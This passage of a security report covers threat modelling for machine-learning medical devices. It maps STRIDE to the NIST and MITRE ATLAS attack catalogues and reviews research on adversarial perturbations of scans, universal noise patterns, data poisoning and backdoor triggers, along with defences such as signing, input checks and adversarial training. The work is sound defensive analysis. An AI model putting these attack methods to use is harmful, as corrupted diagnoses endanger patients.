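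The training set is a data store, so a team can check it against those four categories and then look it up in a catalogue of attacks on AI. This report uses *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy that NIST publishes as AI 100-2.

| STRIDE category | What a team would probably write | What the NIST taxonomy adds |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | An intruder edits scans or labels | Poisoning that makes the model worse in general, makes it wrong about a few chosen cases, or plants a backdoor; "clean-label" poisoning, in which the attacker cannot change the labels |
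| Repudiation | A labeller denies changing an outline, and no log can settle it | Nothing |
| Information disclosure | A thief copies the files | Attacks that recover facts about the training data by questioning the finished model |
| Denial of service | Ransomware locks the files and delays an urgent retraining | Poisoning that leaves the model too inaccurate to use |

The most important difference, in the tampering row, is that access control does not stop every attack on the training data. A team will naturally think of access control because the playbook defines tampering as unauthorised modification. But a partner hospital has permission to send scans, so if somebody there sends doctored ones, no one has broken into the training set and its access log looks normal. Clean-label poisoning is even harder to spot, because an expert who checks the outlines will find them correct. A database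 password stops neither attack, so the manufacturer also has to consider checking the data itself.

The STRIDE entry for information disclosure leads the manufacturer to encrypt the training set. Encryption is worthwhile, but once the model is on the market, attackers can sometimes learn about the training scans from its answers, without accessing the database. Vassilev and colleagues warn that such attacks can work even when the developer kept the data confidential throughout training.

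The catalogue also omits some threats, such as a labeller who denies changing an outline, and it deliberately leaves ordinary attacks on computers, such as ransomware, to other catalogues. A manufacturer that used it alone could plan elaborate tests for backdoors but forget to log who changed which label. Another reason to keep both lists is that neglected conventional weaknesses help attackers carry out attacks specific to AI, according to Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (2019).

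Espinosa notes that ordinary STRIDE can miss poisoning, manipulated inputs and four other AI threats unless the team includes the model, its data and its particular abuses. The comparison above supports this, but not the claim in Espinosa's summary that STRIDE misses these threats altogether. "Tampering" is broad enough to include poisoning, but someone has to know that poisoning exists to list it. Mauri and Damiani (2022) adapted the checklist to machine learning as STRIDE-AI, which *AegisShield* (2025) includes in a review of threat modelling in practice.

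### What the AI catalogues contain

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on classification and prediction models by when they happen, what the attacker wants, what the attacker can control and how much the attacker knows. An attacker may want to make the system unavailable, make it give wrong answers, or extract private information. With generative models, an attacker may also want to get around the limits the developer put on the model's use.

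The taxonomy lists six attacker capabilities, which readily apply to the tumour-marking program. A partner hospital can control training data, and the supplier of a ready-made starting model can control the model. Someone with write access to the image archive can control the scans the program reads in use. The developer of a software library can control source code, and any customer can query the finished program. The sixth, "label limit", is really a restriction, because it describes an attacker who can alter training scans but not their labels.

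Identifying the access each attack requires makes exploitability ratings more specific. To use a backdoor planted through the data, for example, an attacker has to put examples with the trigger into the training set and later put the trigger into a patient's scan. Often the same person can't do both. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both training and test data. But an attacker who can change the training code may not need the data at all, so a manufacturer can't give every backdoor the same low rating.

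An attacker's knowledge of the model ranges from "white-box", where they know everything about it, to "black-box", where they can do little more than send inputs and read the answers. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, but they recommend also studying white-box attacks to test a system against the worst case. This fits FDA's preference for assuming the worst before a device is sold.

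MITRE ATLAS is organised more like an attacker's plan. It is the machine-learning counterpart of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of the tactics and techniques that intruders use against ordinary computer systems. A tactic is something the attacker needs to achieve, such as getting into the system, and a technique is a way to achieve it. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, dates the launch of ATLAS to 2021 and lists Microsoft, Bosch, IBM and NVIDIA among the partners. For the tumour-marking program, the team would use ATLAS to ask how an attacker would find out which model the hospital uses, get access to it, prepare an altered scan and deliver it. ATLAS is better for working out the steps of one attack than the NIST taxonomy, which is more useful for checking that no type of attack is missing.

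Neither was written for medicine. AAMI filled that gap with *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning–enabled medical devices* (CR515, 2025), which FDA has since recognised. It covers data collection, design, deployment, use and maintenance. ANSI's *AAMI CR515:2025* explains that CR515 includes only threats that are unique to machine learning or affect it differently, and that manufacturers should use it alongside AAMI's security standard, SW96.

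CR515 describes 15 types of threat. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, a law firm's summary, names these among them:

- poisoning of the data or the model
- manipulated inputs
- model inversion and membership inference, which extract information about the training data
- attacks on output integrity, which change the model's predictions
- attacks on the AI supply chain, such as a compromised machine-learning library

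Several of these threats may need only conventional controls. If an intruder deletes the program's marks while they are being sent back to the archive, the model has still worked correctly, and the remedy is to protect the connection. A threat's presence in an AI catalogue is therefore no evidence that it needs an AI-specific control.

CR515 is only 26 pages long, so it can't cover 15 threats in depth. AAMI chose the short "consensus report" format because it wanted guidance quickly. Eric Henry, an adviser on quality compliance, told Arnett, the editor of a magazine for hospital equipment managers, that the list of threats is valuable but that CR515 does not make clear how the list fits into manufacturers' existing design controls. Henry would base the threat modelling on an established software security standard and add the CR515 threats where they apply. That seems right, because a separate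 AI threat model would soon differ from the main one on what the device contains.

Even specialists need the shared vocabulary. In an AAMI article about the workshop that led to CR515, Baird recalls that researchers changed 13 pixels in a photograph of a cat and the software then confidently identified it as a toaster. The article presents this as data poisoning, but by NIST's definitions it was a manipulated input, also called evasion, because the researchers changed the input to a finished model. A manufacturer that made the same mistake might inspect its training data thoroughly but leave the hospital's image archive unprotected.

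### Joining threats into attack trees

Attack trees help show how one threat leads to another and whether a control elsewhere already blocks it, which a list of threats doesn't show. In the version closest to ordinary safety analysis, the team puts the outcome it wants to avoid at the top of the tree and works down through the conditions that would cause it. It joins conditions with AND if the attacker needs all of them and with OR if any one is enough.

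For the tumour-marking program, the top might read "a radiologist misses a tumour because the program did not mark it". At least four branches lead there, and any of them is enough:

- Someone alters the scan before the program reads it.
- The model has learned from poisoned data to miss such tumours.
- Someone has replaced the model file.
- Someone deletes the mark before the radiologist sees it.

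All four branches also need the radiologist to overlook the tumour, which is an AND condition. The tree shows that an intruder with write access to the image archive could use the first and last branches, and perhaps the poisoning branch if the hospital returns scans for retraining. Better access control on the archive would therefore help with all three, although the manufacturer would have to rely on the hospital to maintain it. This overlap is hard to see in a list that puts manipulated inputs, poisoning and output tampering on separate lines.

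*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) applies the full sequence to a healthcare system built around a large language model. The system answers questions, reads patient records and calls outside services such as translators. Nagaraja and Bahsi first applied STRIDE to each element and added attacks from ATLAS and from OWASP's list of threats to language models. They then built attack trees for three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking patient records, and disrupting access. They publish detailed results only for the first goal.

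In the attack tree, poisoning works only if the attacker has access to the training data or pipeline, the developer is retraining the model, and the checks on the data are weak. Removing any one of these conditions blocks the route. Prompt injection requires much less, because anyone who can send text to the model can try it.

Each threat's risk score is its likelihood multiplied by its impact, both rated from 1 to 5. A missed critical illness scores 4 × 5 = 20, a corrupted drug recommendation 4 × 4 = 16, an unauthorised procedure 3 × 4 = 12, and confusion between two patients' records 3 × 3 = 9. If several routes lead to the same outcome, the easiest one sets the likelihood, which is sensible because an attacker has no reason to choose a harder route.

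The multiplication is less convincing. A rare attack that could kill many people scores 1 × 5 = 5, below the 9 for mixing up two records, and nothing in the scales justifies that ranking. MITRE and MDIC, like FDA, distrust probabilities for attacks and advise against putting them on attack trees. Nagaraja and Bahsi define likelihood as a probability, but they score it by how much clinical knowledge and technical skill the attack takes. That is a rating of exploitability, so a manufacturer could place their scores on FDA's grid of exploitability and harm without multiplying them. The scores are also the judgement of only two researchers, who plan to ask clinicians and security specialists to check them.

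Mitra and colleagues prefer to start with the connections between parts of the system. They use STPA-Sec, which treats an accident as a failure to keep the system within safe limits. The team draws who or what controls each part and what information comes back, then looks for ways that wrong information could lead to an unsafe action. This suits devices such as automated insulin systems, where the sensor, dosing software and pump may come from three companies, and the combination can give a wrong dose even when each part works as designed. For a program that marks scans for a radiologist, a data flow diagram and one attack tree may be enough.

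### Which threats reach a patient

By now the team may have dozens of threats, which it first filters by whether each one could lead to patient harm. FDA says security risk management is meant to expose how threats can harm patients, among other risks. On the safety side, harm includes delayed or denied care as well as physical injury. A threat passes the filter if the team can describe how it would lead to harm, as in "An intruder alters the scan, the program misses the tumour, the radiologist relies on it, and treatment starts six months late."

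Likelihood plays no part in the filter because the team considers it later, when rating exploitability. The team should also keep threats that an existing control already blocks. MITRE and MDIC recommend asking what would happen if existing controls failed or an attacker got around them. If the team drops the threat of manipulated scans because a radiologist reads every scan, the safety file won't record that the device depends on that radiologist, and someone may later remove the second reading to save time.

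Whether a threat calls for more than standard risk controls can depend on how a hospital uses the device. In what NIST's taxonomy calls an energy-latency attack, an attacker sends inputs that make a model use far more computing time than usual. The delay is a nuisance if the program works through routine screening scans overnight. But if the program moves suspected brain bleeds to the front of an emergency queue, the same delay could kill a patient, so the threat calls for more than standard controls.

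Three attacks in the catalogues are hard to classify because they take information but leave the device working normally. Model extraction, or model theft, recovers information about the model, sometimes enough to build a copy. Model inversion reconstructs features of the training data from the model's behaviour. Membership inference reveals only whether a particular record was in the training set.

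Nagaraja and Bahsi put model extraction in their tree for interference with medical procedures, beside poisoning and replacement of the model. That is questionable, because copying a model doesn't change the output a doctor sees. Theft can affect a patient only if the thief uses the copy to prepare a manipulated scan and gets that scan into a hospital. In the tumour-marking program's tree, theft belongs below the altered-scan branch as an optional step, since attackers can use a substitute model of their own. A manufacturer may want to prevent theft for commercial reasons, but it can't claim that doing so stops altered-scan attacks.

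Inversion and membership inference expose information about training data without changing the device's output. They affect the people whose scans trained the model, who may never encounter the device as patients. The damage can still be serious. If every scan in a training set came from a clinic for one disease, proving that someone's scan was in the set reveals their diagnosis. A patient who no longer trusts the clinic might then avoid treatment, but that harm would result from the patient's decision rather than the device's output, and FDA does not count loss of privacy as patient harm. The clearest solution is to keep both attacks in the security file, since privacy law will require attention to them anyway, and leave them out of the ISO 14971 file unless the team can describe a specific injury.

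Membership inference also shows why an attack's success rate in a laboratory is of little use on its own. In a hypothetical region, 1,000 of 100,000 patients are in the training set, and an attack correctly flags 10% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 100 people in the set and 990 outside it, so a flagged person has only about a 9% chance of being in the set. If the attacker has already narrowed the search to 2,000 people, half of them in the set, the same attack flags 100 correctly and 10 wrongly, and the chance rises to about 91%. The attacker usually needs a copy of the person's scan to attempt this. To rate the threat, a manufacturer has to know who could hold such scans and what else they know, as well as how accurate the attack is.

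### Long lists and box-ticking

The main objection to this approach is that catalogues produce paperwork. MITRE and MDIC acknowledge that a diagram of a modern device can have hundreds of elements. With 200 elements and four STRIDE categories for each, a team has 800 entries before it opens an AI catalogue. Applying the 15 threats in CR515 to the six points in the table above adds another 90. People who have to fill in those 90 entries will often write something like "attacker poisons data", and the few threats that matter will be hard to find among the remote ones. Nagaraja and Bahsi, who support the method, say that threats listed this way are usually "abstract and vague", which makes their likelihood and impact difficult to judge.

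*There are rabbit holes I want to go down* (Thompson, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 12 specialists in medical device security, who don't seem to work from lists. They favour a flexible process in which people brainstorm threats and controls together, and they find clinical workflows useful for deciding what to look at first. They regard patient safety as critical, but how to include it in threat modelling was unclear. Thompson and colleagues recommend linking threat modelling to the safety process and prompting teams to consider harm to many patients at once. That prompt would be particularly useful for a trained model, since every copy can contain the same backdoor.

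The catalogue works best after brainstorming, as a check for gaps. In the playbook's ankle monitor example, the first round of ideas produced no threats of repudiation or information disclosure. The table of which threats usually affect which elements showed that both were missing, so the team knew where to look again. Asking people to think like an attacker is less dependable, according to MITRE and MDIC, because most engineers don't have an attacker's experience.

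Teams can also keep the threat list short without hiding anything by starting with data flows that cross a trust boundary and combining threats that depend on the same access, as with the image archive. They can require every entry to name a person, a route, a change and an injury. "Attacker poisons data" does not meet that requirement. FDA accepts less work for a simple device. In its example, a thermometer with no connections may need few security controls, but the same thermometer in a safety-critical control loop needs many more.

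There is still little evidence that catalogues help. Nagaraja and Bahsi did not compare their results with those of a team working without one, and interviews can show how experts work but not how many threats they miss. But manufacturers have probably done too little more often than too much. Mitra and colleagues read the public summaries of AI-enabled devices that FDA had authorised and found that over 65% gave no security assessment method or an inadequate one. Public summaries omit much of what a manufacturer sends to FDA, so the true share of devices without an adequate method may be lower. No summary mentioned a security risk assessment until 2014, and mentions have become more common since.

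A team can reasonably stop looking for threats when another pass finds no new ones and each empty box has a written reason beside it. For an ordinary device, the list of threats may stay valid until the design changes. For a trained model, Espinosa recommends reviewing the threats at every retraining as well, because the new version may have learned from hospitals, labellers or software that were not on the original diagram.

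## Manipulated inputs

An attacker can alter a scan on its way to a finished model without having helped build or train the device, and the alteration can be tiny. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites tests in which changing pixels by at most 0.4% of their range, a single step on a grey scale from 0 to 255, cut classifiers' accuracy to 25.6% on CT scans, 23.9% on mammograms and 6.4% on MRI.

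### Why a small change can flip the output

Training rewards a model for using any pattern that predicts the right answer, including patterns too faint for people to see. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) tested how much these patterns matter in medicine. They slightly altered each training image until a classifier gave a randomly chosen answer, then relabelled the image with that answer. To a radiologist, these would have looked like ordinary images with the wrong labels. A new model trained only on these images still scored 59% on unaltered tissue slides (guessing would score 11%) and 82% on chest X-rays for pneumonia (guessing would score 50%). It can only have learned from the faint patterns that the alterations had changed. Those patterns carry real diagnostic information, so a model will normally use them, and an attacker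 can alter them without visibly changing the scan.

Mouton and colleagues write the attacker's problem as one formula:

δ* = arg max L(y, f_θ(x + δ)), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x and y | The original image, as a list of pixel values, and its correct label |
| δ and δ* | A change to the image, with one number per pixel, and the most damaging change of that kind |
| f_θ | The model, where θ stands for the numbers that training has set |
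| L | The loss, which measures how far the model's output is from y |
| arg max | The choice of δ that makes the loss as large as possible |
| ‖δ‖∞ | The largest change to any single pixel |
| ε | The limit on that change, often 4/255, or four steps on the grey scale |

Training adjusts θ to make the loss small, whereas the attacker leaves θ unchanged and chooses δ to make it large. Without the limit ε on δ, the attacker could swap in another patient's scan.

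Such small changes are enough because an attacker can make their effects add up. In a hypothetical example, a model scores a scan of 224 by 224 pixels by multiplying each pixel value by either +0.001 or −0.001 and adding the results. Raising or lowering each pixel value by 4 at random typically shifts the score by about 0.9, because the changes mostly cancel. If the attacker instead chooses each direction to match the sign of the pixel's multiplier, all 50,176 changes move the score the same way, and it shifts by about 200.

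Real models are more complicated than this, but chosen changes still do far more damage than random ones. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, calculated a noise pattern that cut one model's accuracy on tissue images from 97% to 12%. Random noise of the same strength had a negligible effect on all seven models they tested. Showing that a model tolerates noisy images therefore tells a manufacturer very little about whether it can withstand attacks.

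### What the attacker has to know or touch

An attacker with access to the model's internals can calculate whether raising or lowering each pixel's value increases the loss. An attacker who sees only the outputs has to use trial and error, submitting altered scans and keeping the changes that shift the output. Outsiders have little chance to do this to a device inside a hospital network, although a dishonest customer could experiment on its own copy. An attacker with neither kind of access can craft the altered scan on a substitute model and then use it against the real one, which is called a transfer attack.

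All of these change a digital file or signal, but an attacker can also change what the sensor records. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) describes patches that someone could physically make and that resemble ordinary obstructions or scanner defects. *A Simulation Framework for Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2024) found that simulated radio interference with cameras misled a wide range of vision models, none of them medical. Physical attackers have less control over individual pixels and usually have to be nearby, but they don't have to break into a network. Someone could easily put a sticker beside a mole to mislead a phone app that assesses skin, but it is hard to think of an equivalent for a CT scanner.

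### Recent tests on medical models

In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) gave their attacker access to the classifier's internals and used an image generator to redraw chest X-rays until the classifier was wrong. AUROC, a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing, fell to between 0.39 and 0.56 for one lung condition, and to between 0.44 and 0.49 for a model that looks for 15 diseases. Clinicians read 95.9% of the altered single-disease images as they had read the originals, but only 73.8% of the 15-disease images. In the remaining quarter of the 15-disease images, the redrawing had changed what a doctor would see, so the classifier's new answer may have been correct.

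A clinical system would not normally expose its model's internals, but an attacker could still have them if the manufacturer used a published model or someone copied the installed file. In *SafeMed-R1* (2025), attacks with similar access cut the accuracy of medical vision-language models, which answer questions about images, to about 25%, although the same models did well on clean images.

Attackers can sometimes manipulate a model's output when only one of its components is public. *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (2026) describes an attack on the image encoder of LLaVA-Med, which turns a picture into codes for the language model. Only 1% of the answers were still correct after the attack. The altered images made the model miss disease that was present and report disease that was absent. The test used a small set of images and one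 encoder, but a manufacturer that takes its encoder from a public library leaves that component's internals open to attackers, even if it protects the rest of the model.

Wang and colleagues' attack on pathology models is more worrying because it uses one fixed pattern for every image. They calculated the pattern from 900 small images in about 13 minutes on a desktop computer, using a single model that anyone can download. The same pattern cut the accuracy of Virchow2, which they had not used to calculate it, from 97% to 26%, and that of Prov-GigaPath from 96% to 49%. An attacker doesn't need to see a patient's slide in advance, so malware in an image archive could add the pattern to every image that passes through.

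The paper concludes that such attacks can compromise even proprietary, regulated products without access to the model. The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that broad. All seven models tested are public and share the same basic architecture, the task was to classify small patches of tissue instead of diagnosing whole slides, and on a second dataset accuracy fell by only about 20%. The result still matters directly to a manufacturer whose product is built on one of the seven models.

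Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, tested an attack that assumes no access to the target model. Using public image models as substitutes, they altered only the background of 1,000 medical images, leaving the diseased area untouched, and tried the images on six vision-language models. They scored the attack from 0 to 1, combining how misleading the answer was with how similar the altered image looked to the original. It scored 0.67 on InternVL, an open model, and 0.41 on both OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These scores rely on a language model's judgment of the answers and do not measure the share of patients who would get a wrong diagnosis. Both companies have since released newer models, and a manufacturer would have to repeat the test on the one it uses.

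An attacker who can change the images entering a clinical system would have everything this attack needs. The same is true of *Medusa* (2025), which targets systems that look up medical references before answering. With changes of at most eight grey levels, it succeeded in 63% to 66% of attempts to corrupt pneumonia reports from LLaVA-Med, compared with 2% to 27% for an earlier method.

Electrocardiograms (ECGs) seem harder to attack with a single pattern. *SCAR* (Jia and Liao, 2025) found that an imperceptible change of about 10 microvolts, applied to every recording, did not work because heartbeats vary so much from person to person. Smoother changes that imitate natural waveforms succeeded 82% of the time on the model used to design them and 58% of the time on another. An attacker would still have to get the pattern into the recording. Jia and Liao suggest using such examples to train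 clinicians to recognise forgeries.

An attack on a device that reads numbers may depend little on the device's model. Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues altered the readings that a glucose sensor sends to a diabetes app in *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (2024). Their attacker used a known Bluetooth flaw and could read the patient's other data, but did not know how the model worked. Because the commercial algorithm is secret, they tested a public one on data from six patients. In some cases, every attempt made it predict high glucose when the real level was normal or low, an error that could lead to a fatal insulin overdose.

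But all the false readings were high, at least 125 mg/dL for a fasting patient and 180 after a meal. A fixed formula given the same readings would probably also have called for insulin. Securing the Bluetooth link would deal with the problem in either case.

### When the threat is plausible for a given device

None of these researchers attacked a patient, so a manufacturer has to judge whether the laboratory conditions could occur around its own device. It can start with how an attacker could reach the input. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) names the scanner, as well as the image archive and the network, as a place where someone could alter an image. *DSTAN-Med* (2026) adds unencrypted links between bedside monitors and hospital software, and compromised gateways that connect them. Mitra and colleagues cite an FBI notice that about 53% of connected hospital devices have known critical vulnerabilities.

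*Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction* takes the opposite view for MRI and considers these attacks generally not a major concern because the systems are closed and need a password. That argument is persuasive for a model inside the scanner, which works on data that has not yet left the machine, but much less so for a program that fetches finished scans from an archive. In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues intercepted and altered CT scans in a working hospital network during a covert security test.

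An attacker's motive is harder to establish. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson and colleagues, 2018), the preprint of a paper that *Science* published in 2019, makes the best-known case. It shows that imperceptible changes can mislead models that read skin and radiology images, and it identifies billing fraud as a motive. If an insurer pays for removing a mole only when a model calls it malignant, a dishonest clinic can profit by altering the photograph and harm the patient with unnecessary surgery. Access control would not stop the clinic, because it is authorized to handle the photograph.

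An attacker with other motives would have to be more determined. *DSTAN-Med* distinguishes an attacker who keeps false readings below the alarm threshold to hide an emergency from one who triggers false alarms until staff stop trusting the monitor. The second approach would suit someone who wants to disrupt a hospital without targeting a particular patient. A manufacturer cannot rule out either, but for many devices an intruder with that much access could do the same damage more simply by deleting results or locking the files for ransom.

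The altered image also has to keep its effect after the hospital's software processes it. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) used photographs of animals to test attacks that rely only on a model's outputs. After JPEG compression, almost none of the images from two methods still worked, while most images from a third lost little of their effect. Attackers can also plan for compression. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes how researchers proposed JPEG as a defence and others then defeated it completely by including the compression step in their calculations.

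Compressing images before an attacker alters them may make the attack more effective. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026), JPEG compression alone reduced one classifier's accuracy from 80% to 66%, a simple attack alone reduced it to 52%, and the same attack on compressed images reduced it to 33%. A manufacturer can check whether this happens with its own device by sending altered images through the real chain from scanner to model.

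### What the clinician can and cannot see

If the change is invisible to people, the disease is still visible on the scan, and a radiologist who reads it without relying on the program can find it. That protection is weaker if the radiologist looks only where the program has placed a mark, and it comes too late if the program decides the order in which emergency scans are read.

Mirsky and colleagues used a generative model to add lung cancer to CT scans or remove it, misleading three expert radiologists and a diagnostic program. Once trained, the model can alter a scan in milliseconds. *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021) reports that even after the radiologists were told about the tampering, they misdiagnosed 60% of the scans with added cancer and 87% of those with cancer removed.

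A more recent study suggests that wholly artificial images are also hard to spot. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes how 17 radiologists in six countries looked at 264 X-rays, half of them made by AI. When they didn't know the purpose of the study, only 41% noticed images made with ChatGPT. After a warning, they told real from fake with 75% accuracy on average, with individual scores from 58% to 92%. Years of experience made no difference. The task was easier in one respect than detecting images altered by CT-GAN, because the whole picture was artificial and often looked too smooth or symmetrical.

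Clinician review is therefore a reasonable control against faint changes aimed at the model, but a poor one against convincing forgeries. A forged tumour would also mislead clinicians at a hospital without AI. The risk of forgery is a reason to protect the images, but retraining the model to withstand faint noise would not reduce that risk.

### Signed images

RSNA recommends attaching a cryptographic signature, linked to the technologist, when the scanner captures an image. The receiving program recalculates a short code from the image and checks it against the signature. If anyone has changed even a single pixel since capture, the check fails. It therefore detects faint noise as reliably as forged tumours, however the attacker calculated the change.

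Digitally signing images does not prevent every manipulation. A compromised scanner will sign a false image, and a genuine photograph of a patient with a misleading sticker on the skin will still have a valid signature. Resizing or compressing an image breaks its signature, so each system that legitimately alters the image has to check the old signature and add its own. An intruder in one of those systems could sign a forgery. The maker of a tumour-marking program cannot add signatures to scanners that other companies built. It can refuse unsigned images, but a hospital with old scanners may then be unable to use the program.

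RSNA also suggests an invisible watermark, which slightly changes the pixels, so the manufacturer would have to confirm that the model performs as well on watermarked scans as on unmarked ones.

### Checks on the input

Input checks try to recognise or clean an altered image when it arrives. There is some reason to expect them to work in medicine. *LatAtk* reports earlier findings that smaller changes can fool a model on medical images than on everyday photographs, but that these changes are easier to detect because they spread well beyond the diseased area. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a check that alters each radiology image slightly and compares the model's predictions before and after. The check needs no retraining, so a manufacturer could add it to an existing product. The paper reports unusually high detection rates,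 even when the attacker knows the model.

The paper also claims that nobody can adapt an attack to evade the check. The history of JPEG compression is a good reason to doubt this until other teams have tried to do so. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) warns that detectors and image cleaners offer no guarantees when they miss an altered image. Ghosh and colleagues found that adding noise to the incoming images or using a compression-based cleaner gave partial protection. Their attack's score for misleading answers fell from 0.75 to about 0.51 on one model and from 0.68 to about 0.32 on another.

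False alarms are a practical problem even for a good detector. Suppose a hospital processes 100,000 scans a year and an attacker alters ten of them. A detector that catches 95% of altered scans and wrongly flags 1% of the others will catch nine or ten of the altered scans but also flag about 1,000 unaltered ones. If staff start ignoring the warnings, the detector won't protect patients. The manufacturer could send flagged scans to a radiologist without the program's marks, which takes more time but fails safely.

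For devices that read vital signs, *DSTAN-Med* includes a filter that rejects readings a human body could not produce. This makes crude tampering harder, but a simple range check would have accepted the false glucose values that Elnawawy and colleagues used, because they kept those values within the range seen in real patients.

### Adversarial training and its price

Adversarial training changes the model itself. The version that Mouton and colleagues used penalises the model for wrong answers on ordinary images and also for giving different outputs on an image and its attacked copy. The model gradually stops relying on faint patterns. They tried it on five medical datasets of very small images and gave balanced accuracy, which counts every diagnosis equally however common it is:

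| Test | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| All five datasets, under attack | 0.04% or less | 57% to 74% |
| Tissue slides, clean | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| Tissue slides, blurred or otherwise degraded | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans, clean | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| Retinal scans, blurred or otherwise degraded | 27.7% | 60.9% |

Adversarial training greatly improves accuracy under attack, but it reduced accuracy on clean images by 2% to 12% across the datasets. Larger models and images might give better results, but models for everyday photographs also lose accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 of these adversarially trained models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. Average accuracy on clean images was 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points lower, depending on the benchmark, and only two of the adversarially trained models beat their ordinary counterparts,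 both by less than half a point.

Defences against manipulated inputs can also be impractical. Jia and Liao (2025), in *CPR*, call the computing burden of adversarial training prohibitive for ECG models. They also consider randomised smoothing, the main alternative with a mathematical guarantee, unsuitable for real-time monitoring because it delays each result. Their method separates the shape of the heartbeat from irrelevant signals, and they report that it matches smoothing's guarantee in a single pass.

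The lost accuracy is a new risk for the safety file, because it means missed diagnoses even when no one attacks. Suppose a screening program reads scans from 1,000 people with cancer each year, and adversarial training lowers the share it detects from 95% to 92%. The program will miss 30 more cancers every year. Unless radiologists catch most of those, the attacks that the training prevents would have to be common or very large to make up for them. The balance could be different in hospitals with poor equipment, since the adversarially trained models in the table did much better on degraded images.

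The protection from adversarial training also depends on the attacks used in it. Mouton and colleagues changed each pixel by at most four grey steps, whereas Pal and colleagues redrew the whole X-ray without that limit but kept it plausible. Pal and colleagues warn that defences designed for faint noise may not work against such redrawn images. A manufacturer that adopts adversarial training should therefore test the finished model against kinds of attack that it did not train on, and compare its accuracy on unaltered images with that of the same model trained normally.

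## Poisoned training data and compromised models

Data poisoning takes one round of work before the device exists and puts the fault in every copy the manufacturer sells, whereas an attacker who manipulates inputs has to alter every scan they want the program to misread. The poisoner has to get false examples past the people who collect, label and check the training data, or into a model the manufacturer gets from someone else.

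### From a false example to a false output

Suppose an engineer who can edit the training set wants the tumour-marking program to miss tumours on demand. The engineer picks some scans that show tumours, adds a small bright square to one corner of each, and relabels them as healthy. Thousands of other tumour scans have no square and keep their correct labels. The model can fit both groups by learning to treat the square as a sign of health that outweighs the tumour, which makes the square the trigger of a backdoor.

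Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *BAPLe++*, write what training tries to make small as a sum of two parts:

Σ L(f_θ(x), y) over the clean examples + Σ L(f_θ(B(x)), η(y)) over the poisoned examples

L is the loss, as in the formula for manipulated inputs. B(x) is the image with the trigger added, and η(y) is the label that the attacker chose. No scan in an ordinary test has the trigger, so the test measures only the first part, and the score can stay normal however well the backdoor works.

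Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, tested this kind of attack on a public set of chest X-rays shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels. Tamang added a white square of three by three pixels to some of the pneumonia images and relabelled them as normal. With 1% of the training images altered, about 47, the model called 98.9% of pneumonia images normal when they carried the square. Its accuracy on ordinary test images was 86.9%, compared with 86.6% for models trained on clean data. A radiologist would notice such a square on a real scan, but Khan and colleagues use faint noise as the trigger.

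Other kinds of poisoning affect test scores differently:

| Kind | What the attacker changes | Ordinary test score | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning that lowers accuracy overall | Labels, at random | Falls | Any test with sound labels |
| Poisoning aimed at one patient group | Labels in that group | Barely moves | The miss rate for that group |
| Backdoor | Some examples, which get a trigger and usually a false label | Normal | A test that includes the trigger |
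| Tampered pre-trained model | The model itself, or the supplier's training data | Often normal | Depends on what the attacker put in |

*Analyzing the vulnerabilities in Split Federated Learning* describes the crudest kind of data poisoning, in which attackers replace labels at random. A manufacturer can lose months of work to it, but the model is unlikely to reach patients because it fails its tests before release.

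Poisoning aimed at one group is more likely to go undetected. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) changed labels from pneumonia to "no finding" in a set of 26,684 chest X-rays, targeting one group at a time across 17 groups by age and sex. When they flipped 75% of the positive labels for women, the model missed significantly more pneumonia in women, but neither its overall performance nor its AUROC for women changed significantly. A manufacturer that checked only the AUROC for each group would have missed the damage.

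The overall detection rate barely changes because the targeted group is a small share of patients. Suppose 60 of 1,000 test patients with pneumonia are children, and poisoning cuts the model's detection rate for children from 90% to 50%. The model misses 24 more children, but its overall detection rate falls only from 90% to 87.6%. Tamang's unpoisoned models varied in accuracy by about three percentage points from one training run to the next, so a drop of that size could easily be mistaken for chance variation.

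Kulkarni and colleagues call these attacks undetectable, which is too strong, since they detected them by measuring miss rates in each group against correct labels. But their results also show how comparing a group only with patients overall could miss an attack. When half of the labels for patients under 20 were flipped, the model's miss rate for pneumonia in that group was still four percentage points below the overall rate, but with three-quarters flipped it was five points above. At some proportion in between, the two rates would match. A manufacturer therefore has to compare each group with its own earlier results as well as with other patients.

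### False text on the open web

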